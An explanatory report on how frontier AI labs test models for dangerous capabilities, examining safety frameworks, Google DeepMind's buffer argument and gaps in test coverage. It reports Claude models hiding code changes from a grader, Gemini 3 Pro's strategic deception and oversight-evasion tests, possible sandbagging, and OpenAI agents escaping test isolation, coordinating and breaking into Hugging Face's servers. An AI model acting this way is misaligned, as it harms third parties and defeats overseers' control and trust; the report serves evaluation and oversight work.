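# What Repeated Testing Does and Does Not Show About the Safety of Frontier AI Models

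## How frontier labs test models and report the results

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI models of their day. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind build the best known ones. Before releasing a new model, these labs test it for dangerous abilities, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. They publish summaries of the results and often justify the release with a testing claim, a statement that the lab tests its models at intervals or continuously and that the latest results fell short of a danger threshold.

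There is no agreed definition of a frontier model. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) defines frontier models by capability and sets no threshold for size or training computation, because the boundary changes as the technology advances. The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, identified frontier developers by the enormous amount of computing power they use. Google DeepMind uses the term for its own most powerful foundation models, which are large models that developers can adapt to many tasks.

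### What the tests measure

A frontier model's abilities emerge from training on very large amounts of text, code and images. The developer doesn't program them line by line, so it finds out what they are largely by testing.

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when testers push it to do its best. Anthropic uses two long virology tasks in which the model has to plan the whole process of acquiring a pathogen. A propensity evaluation measures what a model tends to do when it has a choice. Anthropic (2026) describes one on its Transparency Hub, which summarises its tests in plain language. During some training exercises, Claude models had concealed code changes from the automated grader. Anthropic gave records of those sessions to a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and asked it to summarise the work, but did not ask about the changes. The model mentioned them 96.2% of the time.

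A model that refuses to discuss pathogens does well in a propensity evaluation, but the same refusal spoils a capability evaluation. The low score then reflects the model's training to refuse, and the lab learns little about what the model knows. Anyone who later finds a way around the refusals will have access to that knowledge.

Testers deal with this through elicitation, which means using prompting, tools, computing time and fine-tuning (extra training on a narrower set of examples) to bring out a model's full ability. They often test a "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacks the safeguards that would make it refuse. They may also give the model web search or let it reason at length before it answers. A better method might still have got more out of the model, so a capability score is a lower bound on what the model can do. If elicitation was weak, the model's true ability may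 be a good deal higher than its score.

Safeguards are measures meant to keep a model's dangerous capabilities from causing harm. Some control how the model is used, such as automated filters that block dangerous exchanges, or rules about who may have access. Others protect the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because a thief who copies the weights can run the model without any filters. The risk that remains with safeguards in place is called residual risk.

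### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a lab's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. The core commitments are to add certain safeguards or hold a model back if tests show that the model has reached a certain capability. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels (CCLs). Without safeguards, a model that reaches one may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. On 17 April 2026, Google DeepMind introduced a lower tier, the tracked capability level (TCL), for significant but not severe harm. It described the tier in a note added to the post that had announced the third version of its framework (Google DeepMind, 2025).

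The idea for these policies came from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, in 2023. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. OpenAI followed in December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024. The same month, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks at the AI Seoul Summit, a meeting of governments and AI developers, and four more joined them later. The agreement seems to have had some effect, since seven companies, among them Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, published a first framework or a draft of one in February 2025, when the next summit took place in Paris.

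Twelve companies now have a safety framework. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how these frameworks change, found the same twelve in September 2026 that METR had listed the previous December. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, also names six companies, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, that signed up at Seoul or afterwards but had published no framework.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) is the fullest survey of what the frameworks have in common. It identifies nine elements and records which companies' policies contain each.

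| Element | Frameworks that contain it (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Full elicitation during evaluations | 7 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 |
| Accountability, internal or external | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |

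Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft had all nine. The row on elicitation probably matters most for judging a testing claim. Five of the twelve companies had not committed to bringing out a model's full ability when testing it, and a low score from a test that doesn't do this is weak evidence of safety. The counts also leave out large differences in content. METR notes that xAI and Magic rely heavily on numerical benchmark scores, unlike most of the others, and that NVIDIA and Cohere emphasise risks in particular fields of use over catastrophic ones.

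Half of the twelve companies METR surveyed have since revised their frameworks, Anthropic several times. Zhu compared the commitments in twelve pairs of successive versions and found that 75% of the substantive changes weakened or removed a commitment. Microsoft, for example, had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and now promises to do so at least every twelve. A language model did the first round of coding and no second person coded the changes independently, so the exact percentage is somewhat uncertain. Still, readers of a testing claim should check which version of the framework the lab tested against.

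Frameworks began as voluntary documents, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) still describes most risk management in the industry as voluntary. Two jurisdictions have given the frameworks some legal force. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to maintain a framework and send each update to the EU's AI Office. California requires large developers to publish a framework and, within thirty days of any material change, to publish the new text with a justification.

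### One model from training to release

In September 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5.1 is the version for general use. Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards in fields such as biology and is open only to users Anthropic has vetted. Labs publish a system card, or model card, with a model to report the model's test results and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair describes the path from training to release.

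Anthropic first trained the model on a mixture of web pages, other datasets and text generated by other models, then trained it further to behave as an assistant. The company saved intermediate versions, or snapshots, during training and tested several of them. It bases its final judgement on the version it means to release and on the trend across the earlier ones. Some of the most important tests did not use the final version. The biology experts who probed the model mostly worked with an earlier helpful-only snapshot, because the ordinary model tended to refuse their requests. Even this snapshot occasionally refused, though Anthropic believes the refusals made no real difference to its conclusions.

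Anthropic then compared the results with its thresholds, two of which cover chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can substitute for the rare experts whose scarcity is the main barrier to developing new weapons with that potential.

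In the CB-1 tests, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic regards a score above 0.80 as notable. On a test of virology questions with images, it scored 0.58, against an average of 0.221 for human experts. A third test involved designing DNA fragments that slip past the screening of gene synthesis companies, and the model met all the criteria for only one pathogen in ten. Anthropic doubts that this test tracks real-world danger and intends to drop it. Anthropic concluded that the model may have crossed CB-1 and treated it as though it had.

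CB-2 was harder to assess because no single score determines whether a model has reached it. Biology experts tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model's help and rated how much it added on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means insight comparable to that of a world-leading expert. Their median rating was 2. Two chemistry experts rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. In another exercise, five biologists with doctorates each worked with a specialist in language models to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. The graders could not reliably tell the plans of general microbiologists from those of plant disease specialists, which suggests that the model made up for much of the missing expertise. But the testers also found that it rarely produced new ideas and made errors that only an expert would notice. Anthropic, which wanted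 to release the model, weighed this mixed evidence itself and judged that the model fell short of CB-2, though it acknowledged some uncertainty.

Anthropic justifies release differently for the two findings. For CB-1 it relies on safeguards: real-time filters, controls on who can get exemptions from them, rewards for outsiders who find weaknesses, and security against theft of the weights. It considers the remaining risk of catastrophe low but not negligible. For CB-2 it relies mainly on the test results, although as a precaution it also restricted some biology research that could be used for good or harm. Only the CB-2 reasoning is strictly a claim about what testing showed. Once a model has crossed a threshold, the case for releasing it depends on how well the safeguards hold up. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, the developer usually applies safeguards, evaluates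 how well they work and then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

A lab can also decide against general release. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, whose *System Card* (2026) reported a striking leap in many test scores. Smaller models go through a lighter process. Anthropic used only automated tests to check Claude Haiku 5.5 for chemical and biological dangers. For several risks, it cleared Claude Sonnet 5.5 because the more capable Claude Opus 5.5 had stayed below the higher thresholds.

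Labs publish their test results when they release a model. Anthropic issues a system card for each model and, on a separate schedule, a risk report that covers all its models together. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind published a *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* and a longer *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). The longer report covers the severe risks within the framework's scope: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, automated AI research and harmful manipulation, with a more exploratory treatment of models that pursue aims of their own. The labs write these documents themselves. Outside groups contribute some of the tests, but Anthropic ran most of the tests for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in-house.

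After release, the lab keeps its filters running and watches for misuse and new ways around its safeguards. Later evidence can change an earlier verdict. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that its models cause catastrophe by acting in unintended ways from "very low" to "low", after incidents during cybersecurity testing made it less certain. Labs also retest as models improve, on schedules that differ by company. Google leaves a margin below its thresholds to allow for progress between rounds of testing.

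A safety case is a more demanding way to justify a release. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Whoever writes one has to set out each step from the evidence to the conclusion and answer the specific doubts that would invalidate a step if they were correct. Many of the examples that *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) lists for frontier AI are still sketches or templates.

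## Write out the argument behind the claim

A testing claim usually takes up a paragraph or less of a model card, and most of its reasoning goes unstated. To judge the claim, a reader can write out its premises and conclusion, then check what reason the lab gives for believing each premise.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, published in February 2026 with what was then Google's most advanced model for complex tasks, gives a good example of this argument. Google sets an alert threshold below each critical capability level (CCL), leaving a safety buffer between the two, so that a model should cross the threshold before it reaches the CCL. According to the card, if a frontier model stays below the alert threshold, Google can assume that models it develops "before the next regular testing interval" will not reach the CCL. The card calls this "continuous testing" and says that Google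 tests at fixed intervals and whenever it detects a significant jump in capability.

That passage is mostly a prediction about models that Google has yet to test. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the card reports results in five risk areas. The model stayed below the alert thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, harmful manipulation, machine learning research, and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend). It was above the alert threshold for cyberattacks, as Gemini 3 Pro had been, but Google ran additional tests and concluded that the model was still below the CCL. The buffer reasoning covers only models below the alert threshold, so the card's claim about cyberattacks applies to Gemini 3.1 Pro but not to its successor.

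The card's buffer passage also does not state that a model below a CCL is safe enough to release. That step appears in version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published two months later. Under its risk acceptance rule, Google deems a model's risk acceptable for further development and deployment if the model has reached no CCL or TCL because, according to the framework, such a model "should not possess the capabilities required to substantially contribute" to significant or severe harm.

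The rule doesn't mention alert thresholds, so a model can cross one and still count as acceptable, although Google must then analyse the risk and draw up a response plan. TCLs did not exist in February, so the results on the Gemini 3.1 Pro card are not enough on their own to satisfy the April rule.

### The argument in full

Put together, the card and the framework give roughly this argument:

1. The risk areas on Google's list are the ones that matter for severe harm.
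2. A model below the CCL in one of those areas cannot contribute substantially to severe harm there.
3. The tests measure the capability that the CCL describes.
4. The model showed its full ability in the tests.
5. The model's results fell below the alert threshold.
6. Before the next full test, models will improve by less than the safety buffer.
7. The version in use is the version Google tested, or differs too little to matter.

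Therefore, neither the model in use nor any model that Google develops before the next test poses an unacceptable risk of severe harm.

Testing supplies only the fifth line. The other six connect the result to the conclusion, so if any of them is false, the conclusion may be wrong even when the result is accurate.

Some simple arithmetic shows how two of the premises depend on each other. Suppose that capability, the alert threshold *A* and the CCL *C* all lie on one scale. A model scores *s*, the testers fail to bring out a further amount of ability *e*, and progress before the next test adds *g*. The next model stays below the CCL if

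*s* + *e* + *g* < *C*.

Google knows that *s* is less than *A*, so this is guaranteed whenever *e* + *g* is no larger than *C* − *A*, the safety buffer. Google intends the buffer to cover progress, but weak elicitation uses up part of it. With an alert threshold of 80 and a CCL of 100, a model that scores 75 seems safely below the CCL. But if its true ability is 87, progress of 15 points takes the next model to 102, above the CCL, even though 15 is less than the buffer of 20. Real CCLs are descriptions in words, so nobody can do this calculation exactly.

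### Which premises Google defends

The card refers readers to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) for the thinking behind its testing strategy. This long paper sets out how Google DeepMind plans to prevent severe harm from very capable AI.

Their fullest defence concerns the pace of progress. They assume "approximate continuity", meaning that general AI capabilities grow fairly smoothly with computing power, research effort and data, without large jumps. They give four reasons:

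- Large jumps are historically rare in technologies that many people are working hard to improve.
- Scores on broad benchmarks are fairly predictable. Owen (2024) extrapolated them to models trained with ten times the computation, with errors of up to 20 percentage points. Gadre and colleagues (2024) predicted the average error across 17 tasks to within 1 point.
- On single tasks, models almost never go from guessing to more than 90% correct in one step. Shah and colleagues found only a few cases, and the two they describe each involved roughly ten times more training computation, or more.
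- Specific proposals for how a future jump could happen seem unlikely to them. They take most seriously the idea that some level of coherent reasoning might unlock many abilities at once.

This is decent evidence against dramatic jumps, but the buffer could fail after a much smaller one. Google's framework describes alert thresholds as only "marginally" earlier than CCLs. On most of the tasks where researchers have reported sudden gains, the jump was no more than 50 percentage points, which could still be more than enough to cross a narrow buffer. Shah and colleagues also accept that results on individual tasks are often unpredictable even when the average is predictable, and each CCL concerns a particular kind of ability. They answer that severe harm requires a complex plan, so a model that suddenly improved at one skill would still be limited by its other skills. That seems more convincing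 for making a pathogen, which takes many different steps, than for a harm that depends mainly on one skill.

Shah and colleagues relate progress to inputs such as computation and research effort, and assume nothing about progress per month, because they think AI may soon speed up AI research. The card's prediction, however, runs until the next regular test. If Google schedules that test by the calendar, AI could progress far more before it than it did in the last interval. Shah and colleagues note that labs set buffers either in months or in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. The continuity argument supports a buffer in effective compute, but a buffer in months also requires assuming that the inputs won't accelerate much before the next test. The framework allows Google to test more often or adjust its alert thresholds if progress makes the buffer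 inadequate.

Google supports the premise about versions with a procedure for deciding which versions to assess fully. It runs a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company. After further training of a later version, it compares that version with the last one it fully assessed on characteristics such as size and general benchmark scores, and may add lightweight danger tests. It runs a new full assessment only if the later version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and if Google believes the change could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. Google did fully evaluate Gemini 3.1 Pro, which it built on Gemini 3 Pro.

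The procedure can't detect a change that happens outside the lab. Shah and colleagues describe someone discovering a new way to prompt a model or connect it to tools that requires only ordinary access and greatly improves models already on the market. Users would then have abilities that no one had tested for safety, even though the model version had not changed.

The defence for the choice of risk areas is partial. Shah and colleagues divide AI risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and concentrate on the first two. They argue that mistakes are much less likely to cause severe harm, because ordinary safety engineering already deals with them well. Structural risks are harms that come from many people, organisations and AI systems interacting, with no single one at fault. Shah and colleagues leave these out because addressing them often requires new norms or institutions,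 which a developer can't easily supply. That is a sensible reason for a technical paper to set them aside, but it doesn't show that a release is safe from them.

CCLs are linked to severe harm almost by definition. Google looks for the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and defines each CCL as the minimal set of capabilities a model needs to follow them, so a path that nobody foresaw has no CCL. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) called the levels conservative and said it was unclear how far they would translate into real-world harm. If the levels are too cautious, the testing claim is safer. Harm from a model below every CCL is more worrying, and Google has shifted its position on this a little by adding the lower tier of TCLs. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the research organisation GovAI, argues that Google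 could justify its choice of levels better.

Google mostly assumes that its tests measure the right thing. Nobody can ethically test whether an amateur could build a biological weapon with a model's help, so testers use substitutes, such as a multiple-choice test on how to synthesise a pathogen. Shah and colleagues write that they believe such tasks correlate closely with the dangerous capability, but they don't measure the correlation. A testing claim also requires that any model that could help with the real attack would do well on the substitute, because otherwise a low score doesn't rule out the capability. Some thresholds are vague, which makes this harder to check. For example, Shah and colleagues cite a threshold based on whether a model "meaningfully" increases an amateur's ability to cause severe harm, which testers have to turn into something they can score.

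Google aims for full elicitation but can't be sure of achieving it. Shah and colleagues want testers to put in about as much effort as a motivated attacker would, but a model's performance can always be improved further, and they call the right amount of effort an open question. They cite Glazunov and Brand (2024), who raised scores on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times with techniques that included giving the model tools and letting it reason step by step. Google ran most of the danger tests on Gemini 3.1 Pro in Deep Think mode, in which the model reasons at greater length. In the cyber tests, it compared results with and without this mode and found no sign of higher capability with it, even when it used a lot of computation, which is useful evidence about one elicitation method in one area.

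A model might also do badly on purpose if it recognises that it is being tested. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) includes a section on this possibility for its CBRN tests. Another section covers the key assumptions behind its loss-of-control assessment, so for at least one risk Google has begun to write down premises that the February card left out.

### What "continuous testing" can mean

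Shah and colleagues say that labs can't run these evaluations constantly in practice, so the card's "continuous testing" means repeated testing with gaps. A lab could use the phrase for any of several activities.

| Activity | What prompts it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on a fixed schedule | A date, or a set amount of added training computation | Changes between one test and the next |
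| A test after a capability jump | A large gain that the lab notices by other means | A gain in a dangerous skill that general benchmarks don't cover |
| Checks on each training version | The end of a round of further training | New ways of using a model that has not changed |
| Monitoring after release | Suspicious use and reports of incidents | Dangerous abilities that no one has yet tried to use |

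The definition on the Gemini 3.1 Pro card covers the first two but doesn't give the length of the interval, so a reader can't tell how much progress the buffer has to cover. Testing after a jump is also inherently difficult, because Google must notice the jump before it runs the tests that would measure it properly. The checks on each training version help with this. They are frequent, take fairly few resources, and come closest to the ordinary sense of "continuous", but they mainly detect signs that a full assessment is necessary.

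Monitoring gives a lab information that no test before release can provide, since many users will probably discover abilities the lab overlooked. Shah and colleagues count this as an advantage of releasing models in stages. But it also means users may be the first to find a dangerous ability, which the safety buffer is supposed to prevent.

Labs also test their safeguards continually, which is easy to confuse with testing capabilities. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company continually tests its safeguards against misuse by attacking them in various ways. By October 2026 it had also built an automated system to look for ways past its biological weapons filters. These tests measure how well the filters hold, but give little information about whether the model behind them is below a capability threshold.

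### Anthropic's and OpenAI's versions

Anthropic used to reason much as Google does. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company release a model whose capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the policy's thresholds. The original version required tests every three months and a buffer large enough for a sixfold increase in scale.

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under that policy, and its policy page still includes the findings (Anthropic, 2026). One round of tests was three days late, and some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques. In one risk area, Anthropic had not designed the tests to establish the buffer. Its methods could not give "confident buffer predictions", so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly at the time. Anthropic then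 lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed elicitation, accepting more progress between tests in order to miss less of each model's ability.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and introduced its risk reports as part of the rewrite. Version 3.3 took effect on 26 May. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* judged that, on balance, being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow in practice, but that the benefit depends on how Anthropic carries out the changes.

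Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is much more explicit than a model card. It sets out eight numbered claims and a list of limitations for the risk that a misaligned model causes harm in high-stakes settings. One claim is that Anthropic's threat modelling is sufficient, which corresponds to Google's premise that it has listed the right risks. Another is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The limitations include that those capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes, and that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale. Google's buffer argument holds only if both possibilities are false.

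Anthropic's conclusion about misalignment is also of a different kind. It concerns how likely harm is, whereas for chemical and biological weapons Anthropic still compares models with thresholds, as it did for CB-2. An argument about likelihood can draw on more kinds of evidence, but it is harder to refute with a single result. For instance, the report rates severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has failed to notice as "very unlikely". Each of the four supporting claims supports a rating of only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger rating depends on the four lines of evidence being reasonably independent of one another.

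OpenAI's form of the argument is simpler. It concerns only the model just tested, not the next one, so it needs no premise about progress. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whatever its plans for release. If OpenAI finds that a model is below High, the condition on deployment does not apply, much as a finding below every threshold satisfies Google's rule.

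OpenAI's framework is also clearer about who decides. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. Google's framework assigns such decisions to "the appropriate governance function", and the GovAI reviewer objects that the framework doesn't specify who can block a deployment. The reviewer also notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a separate framework for meeting their legal obligations, so it helps to check which document a testing claim refers to.

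### Why this reasoning appeals to labs

If a model really lacks a dangerous ability, nobody can misuse that ability, even by getting past the filters or stealing the weights. Arguing that safeguards make a model safe requires estimating how well they will stand up to determined attackers, and Shah and colleagues say that more research is needed before the results of simulated attacks can be related to overall risk. Testing for inability avoids that problem. A developer who can show inability also may not need safeguards, which can be expensive to run, slow down responses and block harmless requests.

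A lab can repeat the same tests on each new model and compare the results. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks scored against human performance, the average score rose from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro to 1.27 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, though the model card doesn't give the alert threshold as a number. The cyber results show how early warning should work. Gemini 3 Pro had crossed the cyber alert threshold, so Google tested Gemini 3.1 Pro more thoroughly and kept safeguards in place while it still assessed both models as below the Critical Capability Level (CCL).

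If Google ever finds that its models went from below an alert threshold to above the CCL within one testing interval, the buffer argument fails, because its premise about progress was false for that interval. Errors in the premises about measurement and elicitation are harder to detect this way, because a test that measures the wrong thing, or misses part of what a model can do, will probably do so again in the next round and produce another clean result.

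## Check what the tests cover

A model can pass every test a lab gives it and still be dangerous in a way that nobody tested. Google's argument excludes this only by assuming that the risk areas on its list are the ones that matter for severe harm. A reader can check that assumption by making a table from the model card, or from the longer safety report if the lab has published one:

1. Give each risk that the lab names its own row.
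2. Next to each risk, write down the scenarios the lab tested, including who would cause the harm and how.
3. Add a column for each setting in which the model might work. For current models these should include work with tools, memory that lasts from one session to the next, use inside the lab, and many agents working at once. An agent is a model that carries out a task by taking actions itself, such as running programs or filling in web forms.
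4. Fill in a setting only if the lab describes a test of it, and mark every other cell as empty.

Each of these settings can make the same model more dangerous. With tools, a model can look up facts it never learned and act on them. With memory, it can continue a plan, or a relationship with a user, over weeks. Inside the lab, it may run with fewer filters and more access to the lab's own code and computers. Several agents can divide up a task and share what they find.

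An empty cell means the lab has given no direct evidence about that setting, so a reader needs some other reason to think the model is safe there. It doesn't show that the model is dangerous, since the lab may have run a test without publishing it, or the combination may be harmless.

### Gemini 3 Pro as an example

The table below applies this procedure to Google DeepMind's November 2025 safety report for Gemini 3 Pro. It counts tests by outside groups as well as Google's own.

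| Risk | Scenarios tested | Tools | Memory between sessions | Use inside Google | Many agents at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Helping attackers with low to medium resources | Empty | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| Cyberattacks | Single skills that attackers need; whole attacks in several stages | Command line, Python, web search | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| Harmful manipulation | Changing people's opinions and behaviour through conversation | Empty | Empty | Empty | Empty |
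| Machine learning research | Five research tasks; sabotage of AI research | Yes, but no tasks that need the internet | Empty | Sabotage tests by outside groups | Empty |
| Misalignment | Evading oversight; using facts about its own situation; deceiving users | Yes, in simulated tasks | Empty | Mock research work, by outside groups | Empty |

Fifteen of the twenty cells for settings are empty, including every cell for memory and for many agents. Google did run the model many times on the same task, including 75 attempts at each cybersecurity challenge, but it describes no communication between the runs, so they differ from many agents working at once.

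How much an empty cell matters depends on the risk. Memory probably makes little difference to what a model knows about nuclear physics, but it could matter a lot for manipulation. Google's CCL for manipulation concerns changes in belief and behaviour "over the course of interactions with the model". Google measured people's views before and after a conversation, which gives little evidence about the effects of a chatbot that remembers someone for months.

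The empty cell for tools is more worrying for CBRN weapons. Google found that Gemini 3 Pro's answers were generally accurate but lacked the detail an attacker would need. A model that can search the scientific literature might supply some of that detail, and Google doesn't say whether Gemini 3 Pro could search during these tests.

Even where a lab did test something, the scenarios may be narrow. To design its cyber tests, Google studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the past fifteen years and asked experts what each stage had cost. Its older set of challenges tests one skill at a time, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hardest. Google had expected that set to become too easy, so it had developed 13 new challenges that simulate whole attacks. The model completed none of these from start to finish, so Google concluded that it was below the critical capability level (CCL).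 The older set alone would have given Google much less reason to conclude this. Both sets are modelled on past attacks, so they are a weaker guide to new kinds of attack.

The manipulation study involved 610 people in the UK. Some talked with a chatbot, and others read flashcards with common arguments on the same topic. Google compared how far their opinions moved and whether they would donate to a cause or sign a petition. Those actions are milder than the severe harms they stand in for. The chatbots had more effect than the flashcards on most measures, but Gemini 3 Pro's effect was not significantly greater than Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

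Google's own test for machine learning research is much narrower than its concerns. The concerns include dangerous AI spreading to malicious users, untrustworthy AI assistants subverting research, economic or geopolitical upheaval, and progress too fast for institutions to keep up. The test is five tasks from RE-Bench. Google reasons that all these dangers depend on AI being able to automate or speed up research, so a model that is still poor at a narrow set of research tasks is unlikely to cause them. That is a reasonable shortcut while scores are low. Once a model does well on the five tasks, the results will be little help in judging which of the dangers has become likely.

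The least reassuring result is in the misalignment row. Outside testers found that the model had a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google still judged severe harm very unlikely, because the model had solved only one of four challenges in evading oversight and three of eleven in situational awareness, meaning the ability to work out and use facts about its own circumstances. The case for safety in this row therefore depends on the model's limited abilities, and there is already some evidence that it would act deceptively if it were more capable.

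Google ran its main CBRN and misalignment tests on a similar earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro, and the outside groups also tested an earlier version. Google relied on more general tests to conclude that the final version had not changed materially. It also considered early results from a trial in which novices did biological work in a real laboratory, but that trial used Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Risks that have no row

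The table leaves out some risks because Google doesn't name them. Google chose its four main areas because early research suggested that severe harm was most likely there, and it says it is still looking for others.

The tests don't cover plain mistakes. An agent might misunderstand an instruction and delete important records, with no malicious user and no hidden aim. Shah and colleagues left mistakes out because they think ordinary safety engineering handles them well. That seems right for a chatbot whose answers a person reads before acting, but it is less convincing for an agent that acts directly on other people's systems, where a mistake can do damage before anyone checks it.

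Misuse combined with misalignment has no row either. Suppose a criminal tells an agent to break into one company, and the agent then attacks several others because that makes the job easier. Google's cyber tests measure how well a model attacks the target it has been given, and its misalignment tests measure whether a model could evade oversight or would deceive people. Neither covers a model that goes further than the criminal intended. A model could therefore be below the threshold in both rows and still be more dangerous than either result suggests.

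Google also narrows one of the risks it does name, "harmful manipulation". Its researchers distinguish the harmful results of manipulation from the harm of the process, in which a model gets around a person's ability to reason. The framework covers only the results. That suits a policy about severe harm, but a clean result doesn't show that the model never manipulates its users. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even when its only instruction was to help someone reach a decision.

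### Why no list can be complete

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power also have to find hazards before an accident reveals them. In fault tree analysis, they start from a possible accident and work backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it. In failure mode and effects analysis, they list the ways each component can fail and trace the consequences. Both methods work well when engineers know what each part is for and how it behaves.

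Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* why this doesn't work for general-purpose AI. Nobody writes a full specification of what a large model should do, and its behaviour can change with its scale, the wording of a prompt or a round of fine-tuning. Engineers also don't understand the model's internal mechanisms well enough to inspect its parts for faults as they would inspect a valve. If a company builds a product on someone else's model, the supplier may update the model after the company has checked it.

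No lab could thoroughly test every combination of settings and risks for every model. The table above treats each setting separately, but a real agent may have tools and memory and also work alongside other agents. Four settings that can each be on or off give 2⁴ = 16 combinations, or 80 across five risks. Dividing each risk into scenarios would increase the number further.

Lee and colleagues propose that assurance for AI should be "discovery-driven". A lab would start by testing for the risks it knows about. It would also search for abilities and failures that nobody has listed, by putting the model under stress and trying to make it misbehave. It would add any new findings to the safety argument and gather evidence about them. Lee and colleagues imagine software that updates the written argument after each round of testing, so that the argument always reflects the current understanding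 of the model.

Google has tried this kind of open-ended search on a small scale. Its researchers looked through large amounts of text that Gemini 3 Pro had produced during training and found some strange behaviour, including at least one case in which the model expressed suspicion that it was being tested. They called the exercise a proof of concept and thought that training records would be especially useful to study.

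The weakness of a discovery-driven approach is that it has no natural stopping point. If a search finds nothing new, there may be nothing left to find, or the testers may have looked in the wrong places. Readers can give little weight to a lab's statement that it also looks for unknown risks unless the lab reports how it searched, how much effort it spent, what it found and what it added to its test plan as a result.

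### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In 2026 the labs made several important discoveries by accident. The most serious came in July, when OpenAI models that were taking cybersecurity tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI gives its account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software, and had tried to cut the agents off from the internet and from each other. The agents got around both restrictions. They left messages where other agents could read them, shared discoveries and divided up the work. Many were stuck on very hard problems, some of which may have had no solution, and they began looking for answers on other companies' systems. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among 198 that none of its models had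 ever solved.

The agents ran programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and got login details for the company's messaging platform. They also took control of a group of computers in OpenAI's research network. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products. METR investigated with the AI safety organisation Redwood Research and found the attack was larger than people had thought. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), METR counted about 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face directly over six days, and about 1,200 that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

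In a table like the one for Gemini 3 Pro, this incident would fall into several cells at once. It combined cyberattacks with misalignment, and it happened inside the lab, with tools, among many agents. OpenAI had set out to measure cyber skill and had assumed that each agent would work alone. Cooperation made the agents more capable than any of them would have been alone, so the empty column for many agents is a real gap. The incident is not direct evidence about Gemini, which is another company's model.

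OpenAI also never intended to release the main model involved. Labs usually write model cards for models they release, so a reader who relied only on those cards could not have assessed the model that did most of the damage.

OpenAI had missed some early signs. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't realise how significant this was. They repaired the system and the tests resumed. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI's own security alert led it to the cause three days later. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says that the company at first understood the event mainly as a security issue, and only later saw that models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. A lab that treats security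 and misalignment as separate risks can easily send such evidence to only one of the teams that need it.

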